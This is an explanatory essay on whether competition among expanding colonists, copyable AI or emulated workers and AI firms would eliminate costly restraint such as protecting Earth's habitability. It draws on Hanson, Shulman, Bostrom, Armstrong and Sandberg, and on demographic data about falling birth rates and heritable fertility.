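The cycle begins when a seed, a craft equipped to start a colony, lands at an oasis. An oasis is any place rich in energy and material, such as a star. The colony uses those resources to grow and then launches its own seeds towards other oases. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Hanson assumes that an empty oasis goes to whoever lands first, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that all colonists share it.

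The growth of a lineage from one generation to the next is

G = R/(C A)

R is the colony's resources at launch, excluding what it spent on launch equipment. C is the cost of one seed (unrelated to the restraint cost, c), so the colony can launch R/C seeds. A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. If a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, G is 10. These numbers are our own, as are those in later worked examples unless we name a source.

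Colonists can change all three quantities. A colony that stays longer has more resources to use, a faster or tougher seed takes more resources to build, and fewer seeds survive a longer flight.

### Why G equals 1 at the leading edge

Suppose that colonies at the front of the expansion had a G of 10. Each would found ten new colonies when one is enough to keep the lineage going. A colony could then trade some of this surplus for speed, either by launching earlier with fewer seeds or by aiming at oases further away. It would have fewer descendants, but they would be ahead of everyone else and become the new front. Colonies can keep making this trade as long as G is above 1. If G is below 1, the lineage eventually disappears from the front.

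Among strategies that keep G at 1 or more, the one with the highest average speed therefore lasts at the edge. No surplus remains at that speed, since on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, however many it launches.

In the table, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of them die every 10 light-years. Each row shows the longest flight that keeps G at 1.

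| Launch after | Seeds launched | Length of flight | Time per generation | Average speed, as share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1,000 | 100 light-years | 220 years | 45.5% |
| 30 years | 1 million | 200 light-years | 430 years | 46.5% |
| 40 years | 34 million | 250 light-years | 540 years | 46.3% |

Colonies that launch after 30 years win the race. Between years 20 and 30, a colony's resources double every year, so it is worth waiting. After year 30, they double only every two years, and the extra seeds no longer make up for the delay. Hanson proves more generally that if seeds perish at a constant rate, leading-edge colonists launch only after their colony's growth has begun to slow.

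He applies the result to our own solar system, which colonists of this kind shouldn't leave in earnest until growth here slows. If he is right, competition to settle other stars would do little to relieve pressure on the Earth while growth is fastest.

### What the seeds leave behind

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes how this competition leads colonies at the edge to spend almost nothing on luxuries that don't speed up growth or travel. They grow as fast as they can and neglect what will happen to the oasis after their seeds leave. Ruining the oasis doesn't hurt the lineage's prospects, because the descendants still competing live elsewhere.

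The colonists pass over resources that support only slow growth, because these aren't worth a stop. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He considers whether such a wave could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago, since a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that surrounding matter blocks less than 1 per cent of each one's light. Firms that couldn't leave would have more reason than the colonists to return for the slow-growth resources once the others ran out.

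The example in the table can also show how much restraint would slow a lineage on the frontier. Suppose a colony keeps back a tenth of its resources at launch to restore its oasis. It sends 900,000 seeds instead of a million, and has to shorten the flight from 200 light-years to about 198.5 so that one still survives. Its rivals take 215,000 years to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, and its lineage takes about 115 years longer. The delay is small because doubling the number of seeds adds only ten light-years to a flight.

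Restraint during growth puts a colony at a greater disadvantage. If the careful colony's resources double 18 times in 30 years while its rivals' double 20 times, its lineage reaches the far side of the galaxy about 1,700 years, or nearly four generations, late. People at the oasis would also need this kind of restraint, because restoring the air afterwards doesn't help anyone who has already died.

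Restraint is more likely to survive behind the edge. Some colonists might give up the race and stay at an oasis after most of its seeds had left. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one, so those who stayed could keep it indefinitely. Selection works against leaving anyone behind, but only weakly, and he thinks the habits of those who stay could be close to arbitrary. They might look after the oasis or strip it further. Their habits would determine what most of the settled region was like long after the fastest colonists had passed through.

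Hanson is modest about how widely his model applies, estimating "at least a 5 percent chance" that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. His evolutionary analysis needs enough generations of colonists, as well as the usual variation and inheritance. Hanson also admits that the 1998 paper largely leaves out slower waves of colonists with different values, who might arrive later and use what the first wave ignored.

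### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman questioned whether the fastest colonists would need such narrow goals. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The "Locusts" care only about expanding, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with people who lead rich and happy lives. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand as the Locusts do and wait to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

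Eudaimonian seeds would have to carry one instruction that Locust seeds don't, telling them to change course at the end. A seed needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data anyway, and Shulman suggested that the extra instruction might slow it by as little as one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more. Error-correcting codes could keep the instruction intact over that time.

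Even a penalty that small would decide the race if there were no limit on how far colonists could go. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so colonists can settle only a limited number of them. This also limits how much they would burn. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to copy the Locusts at first, using up whole solar systems wherever that made them noticeably faster, because they would gain more territory to fill with happy lives. As the universe filled up, a little extra speed would gain them less and less territory, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases.

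This is a good answer to the claim that competition eliminates every value except expansion, but it helps much less with habitability. The Eudaimonians can postpone happy lives for billions of years because the people who will live them don't exist yet, whereas the people on Earth need air while the firms around them are growing. A firm that cared about those people could leave the Earth alone and behave like a Locust everywhere else, giving up one oasis out of billions. But it would have to give up the Earth at the start of the race, when it might have no other oasis.

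### A race with few generations

Selection among colonists also needs many generations, and colonization may take only a few. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that automated machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and power plants around the Sun. The swarm could then launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach. In one version, two probes fly to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 per cent of light speed, and the launches use six hours of the swarm's power. Each probe that arrives builds a similar swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy, so probes would reach nearly every star within two or three generations.

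Armstrong and Sandberg point out that Hanson's colonists make short jumps, which gives their cultures many generations in which to drift towards rapid expansion and waste. Long flights give them far less opportunity to drift. If careful and careless colonies start in equal numbers, and careful ones leave 1 per cent fewer successors, careless colonies outnumber careful ones by 1.03 to 1 after three generations. After the 500 generations it takes to cross the galaxy in the earlier example, the ratio is about 150 to 1.

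The calculation depends on very light probes and very little dust in space. The self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would use 11,400 years of the swarm's power instead of six hours' worth. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable, and note that if large dust grains were ten times as common, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our small group of galaxies.

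A short race also preserves the first colonists' policy, even if it is careless. If the first firm to launch does not care about habitability, two or three generations are too few for a better policy to replace its own.

Nor was the plan designed for a contest. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, concedes that competitors might behave differently, and works out how much speed they could buy. Suppose colonists can turn matter completely into energy. If they make a fraction f of their material into probes and burn the rest to launch them, then

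speed, as a share of light speed = √(1 − f²)

Burning half of the material gives 87 per cent of light speed, burning 90 per cent gives 99.5, and burning 99 per cent gives 99.995. The last step adds only half a percentage point, but over a billion light-years it gets the probe there about 5 million years earlier, and whoever reaches an empty galaxy first gets it. Sandberg finds that if each side can see what the other is doing, the side with more resources can reach every target first. Eudaimonians could therefore keep up with Locusts only if they burned about as much.

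Stripping nearby oases can also help a group reach a distant target first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A slower group would need 361 years, but if it first spends time gathering material nearby, it can launch faster probes and arrive after 214. This looks much like Hanson's frontier, but with one stop instead of hundreds.

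Dust and radiation limit how fast probes can go, and Sandberg concludes that the material burned for speed would be very small compared with the territory it opened up. He makes an important exception for rivals that have all reached the speed limit, because each can still improve its chances by launching more probes, like someone buying extra lottery tickets, and this can use up any amount of material. In a standard economic model of such a lottery, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal rivals then together spend half the prize's value, and ten spend 90 per cent. So it seems too early to rule out large-scale waste, even if selection has no time to act.

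### Rules before departure

Even if settlement need not be wasteful, Sandberg doesn't think every form of it is safe. Colonists who are far enough apart can't enforce agreements, so bad or missing rules could still lead to enormous losses. A podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, concludes that now is the time to decide what rules should apply to all our descendants, while all humans are still on one planet or just above it.

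In Hanson's model, the home system can punish colonists who break its rules while it is growing and innovating quickly, because ships that leave later are better and more numerous and can overrun the earlier colonists. As growth at home slows, later ships lose this advantage. Once enough colonists with different aims are far away and moving fast, the home system can no longer influence those at the front with threats or rewards. A government that wanted every colony to spare inhabited planets would have to ensure this before then.

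Shared rules might also cause some of the expansion they were meant to restrain. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group worried about runaways might send "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for the territory.

### Firms on one planet

Most of the conditions that make competition on the frontier so harsh don't apply to firms on Earth. Almost all land already has an owner or a government, so a firm can't claim a site just by getting there first. A signal crosses the planet in a fraction of a second, and inspectors can reach nearly any factory within days, so a firm that broke an environmental law couldn't escape the penalty by moving farther away. Governments might still be unwilling or too weak to enforce such a law against AI firms.

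The atmosphere is the main exception. Nobody owns its capacity to absorb smoke and carbon dioxide. Where no law limits emissions, that capacity is much like an empty oasis in Hanson's model, and firms can use it up on a first-come, first-served basis.

Firms on Earth would also have a different reason from frontier colonies for neglecting their surroundings. A colony ignores the future of its oasis because its seeds have left. A firm stays, so it can ignore only what its machines don't need. If it can't move to a richer site, it may eventually use the poor ones too, including land that colonists in a hurry would have ignored.

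In the frontier example, keeping back a tenth of a colony's resources lowered its average speed by about 0.05 per cent, whereas an AI firm on Earth that spends a tenth of its profit on filters loses a tenth of its growth. But a slow firm on Earth keeps its land and can go on growing, while a slow colony may find that rivals have already settled the oases ahead.

Hanson's frontier model becomes more relevant once industry moves into space, even if it never leaves the solar system. A firm with mines on Mercury and factories in orbit would no longer need Earth's rivers or mild weather, so it could abandon a spoiled Earth much as a colony abandons its oasis. It still couldn't easily hide from the law, since light travels from the Sun to Neptune in only about four hours.

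Sparing the Earth could also come to require very little sacrifice. If Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors surrounded the Sun completely, they would leave the Earth in darkness. A gap wide enough to keep the whole Sun in view from Earth would take up about one part in 70,000 of the swarm. If all the firms in the swarm shared that loss equally, none would fall behind, and even a firm that alone bore a loss of that proportion would lose almost no share over 44 doublings. But the gap would let through about 260 million times as much power as humanity uses today. A small firm could grow many times larger by putting its own mirrors there, so people on Earth would depend on the other firms, or a government, to keep it out.

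## Copyable workers and the return to subsistence

If a careful firm earns too little to keep running, it closes instead of just losing market share. Hanson's work on emulations is the most detailed account of how competition could push incomes that low, and much of it applies to any worker that a company can copy like a file.

### Copying until the wage meets the cost

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is a software emulation of a human brain. Someone offers to pay for a second copy of her. She has no strong feelings about being copied, so she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are high, the copy can even start in debt and pay back the price of its computer. It needs no childhood or law school. Copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept. By then there are more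 lawyers than ever, many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same woman.

Suppose running a copy costs $3,000 a year, including computer rental and electricity, and clients hire four times as many lawyers whenever the wage halves. We made up these numbers and those in later examples, except where we name a source.

| Copies at work | Yearly wage | Total wages | Total left after running costs |
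|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $60,000 | $60 billion | $57 billion |
| 4 million | $30,000 | $120 billion | $108 billion |
| 25 million | $12,000 | $300 billion | $225 billion |
| 100 million | $6,000 | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| 400 million | $3,000 | $1,200 billion | 0 |

Someone who owned all the copies would stop at 100 million, where the most money is left over. Competing owners add more, because an owner gains nearly $3,000 a year from one more copy, while the resulting fall in the wage reduces what everyone's copies earn.

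*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is a book-length forecast based on this mechanism ("em" is short for emulation). In a passage reprinted by Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. The second assumption fails if one developer owns the only good AI lawyer, which is why Hanson's rule for wages includes a term for competition. He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that job. Training that costs $1 million adds a quarter of a cent per copy when there are 400 million copies, but $10,000 when there are only a hundred. Rare specialists would therefore earn more, though most of the difference would pay for their training.

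Bostrom reaches the same result from population growth. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and he thought a population of emulations could double in days. If copies double every week and the economy doubles every four weeks, income per copy falls to an eighth of its starting level after four weeks. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt, even in a fast-growing economy.

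The same can happen with workers that aren't copied brains. Shulman (2010) extended his argument about emulations to intelligent software in general in the abstract of a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. AI may fit the wage mechanism even better, because an AI with no wishes about its pay will work for exactly what it costs to run, whereas a human lawyer might refuse to be copied into poverty.

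### Restraint without a surplus

Firms pay for restraint out of what they earn above the cost of staying in business. A careful firm might run 1,000 copies of the lawyer and spend $30 a year per copy on cooling its computers without warming the nearby river. At an annual wage of $6,000 per copy, it has $3 million left after running costs, and the cooling takes 1 per cent of that. At $3,000, the wage covers only the running costs, so the firm loses the $30,000 a year it spends on cooling. Closing some copies doesn't make it profitable, because each remaining copy still loses money. Savings of $300,000 would cover the losses for ten years.

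If every firm paid for the cooling, the wage would settle at $3,030, and none of them would fail until a newcomer skipped the cooling and undercut them with costs of $3,000.

How close wages would come to running costs matters a great deal here. *The Age of Em* forecasts that almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities, once there are copies of about 1,000 humans competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In the example, that allows any wage up to $12,000. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of the book, also titled *The Age of Em*, guesses that typical incomes would be about 10 per cent above subsistence. That would leave $300 a year per copy, ten times the cost of the cooling.

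So a cheap form of restraint could survive in the economy Hanson describes, though firms that practised it would still grow more slowly. It would disappear only if competition were much fiercer or restraint cost much more than 1 per cent. Firms may also spend part of the gap between wages and hardware costs on training or on keeping the copies sane, which would leave less for protecting rivers.

### Who collects the rents

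The 400 million lawyers in the table are poor, but their clients pay them a total of $1,200 billion a year, which the copies spend on computers and power. Shulman expects the price of computing to rise as wages fall, until the two meet. If each copy's computer costs $1,000 a year to supply but rents for $3,000 because computers are scarce, the owners of the computers make $800 billion a year above their costs.

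Economists call such income rent, a payment for something scarce beyond what it costs to supply. Computers might not stay scarce, since Hanson expects factories to make them quickly. But nobody can manufacture more land, and the owners of good sites, ore and energy would keep collecting rents however many chips there were.

An economy that pays subsistence wages can therefore still have wealth to spare. Hanson expected total wealth to rise as wages fell, so that a person who owned a mixture of land and company shares could stop working and still get richer. He also thought governments would do better to tax copies than to ban them, though if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Econlib reports that Hanson and Bryan Caplan, an economist who disputes much of the book, agree that humans could consume far more than subsistence while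 machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to cover their upkeep.

Bostrom was gloomier in a passage of his book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 18* quotes. He wrote that most humans might be "idle rentiers" who are very poor and live on the small income from their savings. The two forecasts are compatible, because rents make people comfortable only if they own enough property and don't divide it among too many heirs.

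*The Age of Em* also predicts that wages will make up a larger fraction of world income. This need not hurt owners, because ems at subsistence would pay most of their wages to whoever supplies their hardware and energy.

Owners could pay for restraint out of these rents, and they are safer from selection than workers are. A landowner who spends all of this year's rent on protecting a river still has the land next year, while a copy that overspends by a few dollars can't pay for its computer. But owners who spend part of their income on the river still lose share to owners who reinvest every dollar. If they hold 1 per cent of all property when growth ends, they may keep it indefinitely, but the rent on it would have to make up for the damage done by the owners of the other 99 per cent.

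The theft that Bostrom feared need not be violent either, because powerful competitors could get governments to pass laws that favour them.

### What copying selects for

At first, a wage might stop falling because most people refuse to be copied into hardship. Hanson calls this a values limit. At a subsistence limit, by contrast, copies paid any less would work too badly to cover their costs. He doubts that a values limit would last. If nine lawyers in ten refuse to make copies for less than $6,000 and the tenth accepts $3,000, copies of the tenth fill the market. Lenders would speed this up by looking for people like her, since her copies are the most likely to repay their loans.

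In the long run, he expected selection to favour lineages whose values earned the best return on everything they bought, including leisure. People who made copies just because they liked having them would multiply for a while and then run out of money. The winning lineages would give up only "frills", meaning purchases that don't raise productivity enough to cover their cost. Cooling that protects a river is a frill in this sense unless a customer or a law rewards it.

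Bostrom describes two scenarios in which much more could be lost. In the first, the "mindless outsourcers", engineers learn to separate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. An emulation stops doing its own arithmetic because a specialised module is cheaper, then hires a language module, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and manage its life. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich and very complex society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom allows that modules might work well only when tailored to one another, in bundles about the size of a human mind, but he sees no reason to be confident of that.

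In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the minds stay conscious but lose humour, friendship, sport and everything else that people do for its own sake, because copies that only work can pay for more copies. The fittest life may be unending drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares such minds to the viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman copied in dishes of raw materials in 1967. The fastest-copying strands came to dominate, and after 74 generations a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. Selection discarded whatever didn't help the RNA get copied, but the RNA had no other task. A mind working as a lawyer would still have to understand contracts, and nobody knows how much of a human personality that takes.

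Play and art might make a mind more productive, in which case competition would preserve them. *The Age of Em* predicts that ems (emulated human minds) will work perhaps twelve hours a day but spend their leisure in virtual worlds of great beauty. It expects the most productive ems to be people who tend to be married, religious and agreeable. Caplan replied, according to Econlib (2016), that employers would instead copy the most robot-like people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Both sides are guessing about which temperament does the best work over a long career.

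Play might also survive as display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a good joke may advertise a good mind. Bostrom gave three reasons not to count on this. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which copies would not need. Auditors could inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today would rather check a borrower's bank statement than judge his wealth by his Rolex. And some displays are merely wasteful, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

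These arguments support play more strongly than they support environmental restraint. A copy that rests in a beautiful forest works better afterwards, and its owner benefits, but the forest can be virtual. A real forest takes up land, and most of the benefit from its cleaner air goes to others.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Selection could act on groups of copies as well as on single minds. Shulman called such a group a superorganism if its members willingly die for its shared aims. Its owner could save the lawyer's state when she is rested and at her best, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over, but it works only with copies that don't mind being deleted.

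Suppose a superorganism gets twice as much work out of a computer as an ordinary copy does. If an ordinary copy earns $3,000 a year on a machine, the superorganism can pay up to $6,000 a year to rent it. Once rents rise above $3,000, ordinary copies can't earn enough to pay for the computers they run on.

The members' sacrifices serve the superorganism's aims, which may or may not include a habitable Earth. If they do, restraint could be unusually secure, because a copy that lasts an hour has no time to change its mind, and the next one starts from the same file. The extra productivity would also cover the cost of restraint many times over, until a lineage that didn't care about the environment adopted the same methods. Shulman expected competitive pressure to be dangerous because, where falling behind means going below subsistence, owners would try alterations to their copies that raised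 output even at some risk of insanity or changed values.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answered that a superorganism gains little that property and contracts don't already provide. An em could agree before its creation to be deleted when it can no longer pay. Keeping the values of many minds identical would be costly, and short-lived copies of one template couldn't accumulate what each learned on its job. He accepted that copying might make loyal groups somewhat larger, but saw no reason why they should span a civilisation. This is a good objection to the idea that a superorganism would run the world. It is less reassuring for ordinary wage earners, since an em that accepts deletion under a contract undercuts them just as well as one that accepts it out of loyalty.

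### Whether only a singleton could prevent it

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes many cases of one pattern, in which competition eliminates whatever is unprofitable. He names the pattern after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem. In one case, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their days making art. Their descendants fill the island. Rats that give up art to look for food die a little less often, and eventually no rat makes art. Rats that eat fewer nuts because the supply is running out also lose to those that don't. Alexander argues that when competitors can gain more of what a competition rewards by sacrificing some other value, those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest must follow or die out.

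Art lasts on his island as long as there is spare food. He thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold the pattern back in human societies, and that technology could weaken these protections. Copying workers is a clear example, since it can quickly use up any spare resources.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness can win if people are, say, only 95 per cent selfish. *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) adds that real competition destroys less than the theory predicts, since governments hand out relatively little corporate welfare and few states seize most of their people's wealth. These are fair points about the present, when most people in rich countries live far above subsistence, but they are weaker evidence about an economy at subsistence. A firm that gives away 5 per cent of its income does well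 enough when lawyers earn $6,000, but when they earn $3,000 it fails unless its rivals give too.

Bostrom considered two remedies. One is to prevent minds that care only about reproducing from ever arising. He thought this hopeless, partly because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. The other is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their hobbies. A country that did this alone would produce less than countries that didn't, and selection would resume among countries. It might even drop the policy in advance if it foresaw falling behind. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors.

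His claim is conditional. He said we have no strong reason to think competition won't favour joyless or mindless workers, not that it will, and he warned that a singleton might itself become a permanent tyranny. He also defined "singleton" very broadly, to include a stable alliance of leading powers or a widely shared moral code that can enforce itself, so his "only" rules out fewer arrangements than it seems to.

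It does exclude safety without any common authority. Assadi gives one way such safety might arise. If defence is much easier than attack, a region can ignore competitive pressure, however rich its neighbours become. That could protect the region's art and leisure, but not its air, which neighbours can still pollute.

### How bad such a future would be

Hanson doesn't think life at subsistence would be bad. Almost all animals have lived that way, as did most humans before industry. An em's poverty would be milder than theirs, since software need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain. He argued in 1994 that people who choose to make many poor copies of themselves rather than remain one rich person are like parents who prefer children to a life of ease, so the result isn't worse by their own standards.

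The last argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because copying selects for people who don't mind living this way. After enough rounds of copying, nearly every em would approve of its life, even if most people alive today would hate it. But natural selection also helped make humans fond of being alive, and few people conclude that they are wrong to be.

Some ems might live very well. In comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader suggested that rich ems would pay for copies of themselves who did nothing but enjoy life, until most ems were such copies. Another replied that he wouldn't want a copy to have fun that he could never remember.

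Bostrom's complaint isn't about poverty. If the workers were content, that would partly meet his objection to the second scenario, but in the first there is no one who could be content. He added that the outcome would be a disaster even if some happy minds survived on their own property, because everything else within reach would go to minds that did nothing worthwhile with it.

A separate worry is that humans, who need air and farmland, could die out. According to another Econlib (2016) post, Hanson rated human extinction before any ems exist a 2 and reaching the age of ems a 5. He still gave a 4.9 to a future where biological humans died out a year after that. Caplan isn't worried that machines will kill everyone, but he wrote that it would be the worst thing that ever happened. They disagree about how much it matters that some of the survivors are human, and better evidence about how ems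 would live couldn't settle that.

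## Whether falling birth rates refute the Malthusian prediction

In 1798 Malthus argued that the poor could never escape poverty for long, because whenever their lives improved they would raise more children, until there were too many people for the food. Since then, people in most countries have had fewer children as they became much richer. Demographers call this fall in birth rates, which followed rising income and falling mortality, the demographic transition. Copyable workers might multiply until they earn only their running costs. But if people can live in plenty without multiplying, perhaps an economy of AI firms could too, and careful firms would keep the surplus that pays for their filters.

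### How far births have fallen

Women had an average of 3.3 births around 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). Philstar's *UN agency* (2026) reports that the United Nations Population Fund puts the 2026 figure at 2.2. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay the same size, or slightly more where more children die young, and over half of all countries are below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*.

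The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It gives an 80 per cent probability of a peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

Even this projection may be too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate that world fertility is at most 2.19 births per woman in 2026, just below the replacement level of about 2.20. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion near 2056. They concede that the 0.01 gap is within measurement error. But very low fertility has spread well beyond rich countries. Thailand had 0.87 births per woman in 2025, Colombia 1.01 and Mexico 1.51.

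In their 2025 book *After the Spike*, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the world's population won't level off after its peak unless birth rates recover. If women everywhere had 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and 10 billion people would become about 350 million in ten generations. We calculated these figures ourselves, as we did the other worked numbers below unless we name a source.

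Average income has moved further above subsistence. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), put world population growth at just over 1 per cent a year and economic growth over the previous three decades at about 3 per cent. At those rates, average income doubles every 35 years. Malthus expected slower economic growth and faster population growth than occurred.

### Nine children per woman

Bostrom nevertheless thought that Malthus would eventually be right if social and economic conditions stayed as they are. People's wishes about children evolved before contraception and long schooling, and natural selection has had only a few generations to change them. He expected it eventually to favour a dislike of contraceptives, a strong desire for big families, and perhaps less interest in extended education. Culture could raise birth rates sooner. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist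 sect that opposes birth control. Hutterite women had nine children on average, according to a 1985 study he cites, and the sect was growing even though many members left.

Suppose a sect of 50,000 people averages nine children per woman, and half of those children leave when they grow up. The other 8 billion people average 1.8 children per woman, as do those who leave the sect. Half of all children are girls, everyone survives to have children, and a generation lasts 30 years.

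| Years from now | Members of the sect | World population | Sect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 8.0 billion | 0.0006% |
| 150 | 2.9 million | 4.7 billion | 0.06% |
| 300 | 166 million | 3.2 billion | 5% |
| 360 | 842 million | 4.5 billion | 19% |
| 420 | 4.3 billion | 13.2 billion | 32% |

World population falls for three centuries, then rises above today's level within another 120 years. For most of that time, a demographer looking at the total would see only decline. The total eventually grows even though the sect never becomes a majority. Half of the sect's children keep joining the rest of the population, so its share levels off at 37.5 per cent.

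Some real communities have grown faster than this sect. Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York State, grew from 7,400 people in 1990 to 18,300 in 2005, according to the forum post *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?*. At that rate the population doubles about every eleven and a half years, although some of the growth may have come from people moving there.

### The dream time

Hanson gave the best-known version of this reply in his 2009 essay "This is the Dream Time", where he argued that the present abundance is a brief exception. Our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence in a fragmented world where innovation was slow, and he expected our distant descendants to live that way too. In passages he quotes in *Dreamtime Drift*, he says that our lives are dominated far more than theirs by "consequential delusions", meaning false beliefs and values that make people leave fewer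 descendants. Rich people can hold these because wealth cushions their mistakes.

Assadi offers two reasons to take this seriously. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back down. Second, technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the practices that suit any one stage of it, but selection would have time to do so if technology stopped changing.

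The limit on wealth could arrive surprisingly soon. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 300 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The population in the example starts to recover at about the same time. But efficiency gains or industry in space would postpone the limit, and a recovering population would still have to grow faster than the economy before anyone became poorer.

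Fifteen years later, Hanson thought he had come close to the truth but hadn't noticed that culture itself now changes faster, or considered how painful a return to stronger selection might be. In *Staying Like Foragers* he says our civilisation will likely fall and be replaced by others, such as ones built by the descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews).

### Whether inheritance can outrun culture

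This argument requires that people from large families tend to want large families themselves. There is solid evidence of such a link, but the link is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes that found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between the family sizes of mothers and daughters. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s, though most earlier studies of rich countries had found it stable or growing.

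Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, worked out what even a modest link would do to the UN's forecasts. The UN assumed that fertility in countries past the demographic transition would drift back towards a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this with an equation that biologists use for heritable traits:

change in fertility per generation = h²(θ − f)

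Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the families that children come from, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. If three women have no children, two and four, then f is 2. Two of the six children come from a family of two and four from a family of four, so θ is 3.33. Collins and Page set h² at 0.3, the middle of the usual estimates. At that value, fertility in this example would rise by 0.4 children per woman in one generation.

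In their median forecast, world fertility is 2.21 at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's assumption. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and Europe's fertility recovers to 2.46.

They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, for which θ always equals f + 1. Their equation therefore has the odd consequence that once a country has passed the transition, its fertility tends to rise by 0.3 children every generation, however high it already is. Real fertility has been falling much faster than that. Surveys in the Philippines found 2.7 births per woman in 2017 and 1.7 in 2025, a drop that selection in this model would take a century to reverse.

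An earlier forecast of the same kind has done badly. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement. Birth rates in most rich countries have fallen since. Collins and Page are more cautious and allow that new ways of life could delay or slow the recovery, including virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together.

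In a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), people inherit a preference for a large or small family, but can live the small-family life only if they have seen somebody else do it. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reports that 80 per cent of the model's population prefers small families at the start. Everyone still has many children until the first small families appear, and small families then spread quickly. The minority who still want many children grow as a share of each later generation, and if children reliably inherit their parents' preference, high fertility always returns. Fertility stays low only if people keep inventing new ways of life that lead to small families, because each new one attracts descendants of those who resisted the last.

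Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed that decline doesn't even require a stream of inventions. Spears and Geruso are among the authors. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has, and p the share of them who keep the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

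p × F < 1

To maintain its size, a group that averages three children per woman, or one and a half daughters, must keep two-thirds of those daughters, while a group that averages 2.4 children must keep 83 per cent.

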